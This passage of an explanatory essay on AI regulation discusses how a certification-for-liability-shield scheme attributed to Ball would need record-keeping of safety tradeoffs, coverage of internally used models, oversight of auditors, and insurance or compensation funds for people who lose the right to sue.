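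Inspectors would also need to know which risks a developer noticed and chose to accept. Kierans and colleagues want developers to record the reasons for decisions that trade safety against other goals. They cite research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where operators could follow formal procedures while avoiding uncomfortable facts about safety. Aviation rules already require companies to keep records of flight software from design to use, which lets authorities trace a fault to its source.

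The checks would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since developers may run their most advanced systems for long periods before releasing them. Ball's scheme could do this because it certifies companies instead of individual models. But its audits are annual, and he notes that developers update their models almost weekly. Auditors might have to monitor companies continuously or review each major change.

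Someone would also have to check the auditors. Ball's threat to revoke an organization's license is severe, but if one organization certified most of the industry, officials might hesitate to revoke its license because that would expose many careful developers to lawsuits at once. A commission that could fine a negligent auditor or suspend a single developer's certificate could use those penalties more often.

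Conditions could also require developers to show that they can pay, as suppliers required of implant makers before Congress protected the suppliers. A developer might have to carry insurance or contribute to a fund that compensates victims who lose the right to sue. This would answer the strongest objection to Ball's plan. Premiums based on a company's safety record would also restore part of the lost incentive for safety.

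Every added condition makes the scheme more expensive for developers, who can stay out and face ordinary liability instead. Ball regards that choice as a market test between the two systems. But developers would choose the system that costs them less, and they would have no reason to count the losses of people who could no longer sue them.
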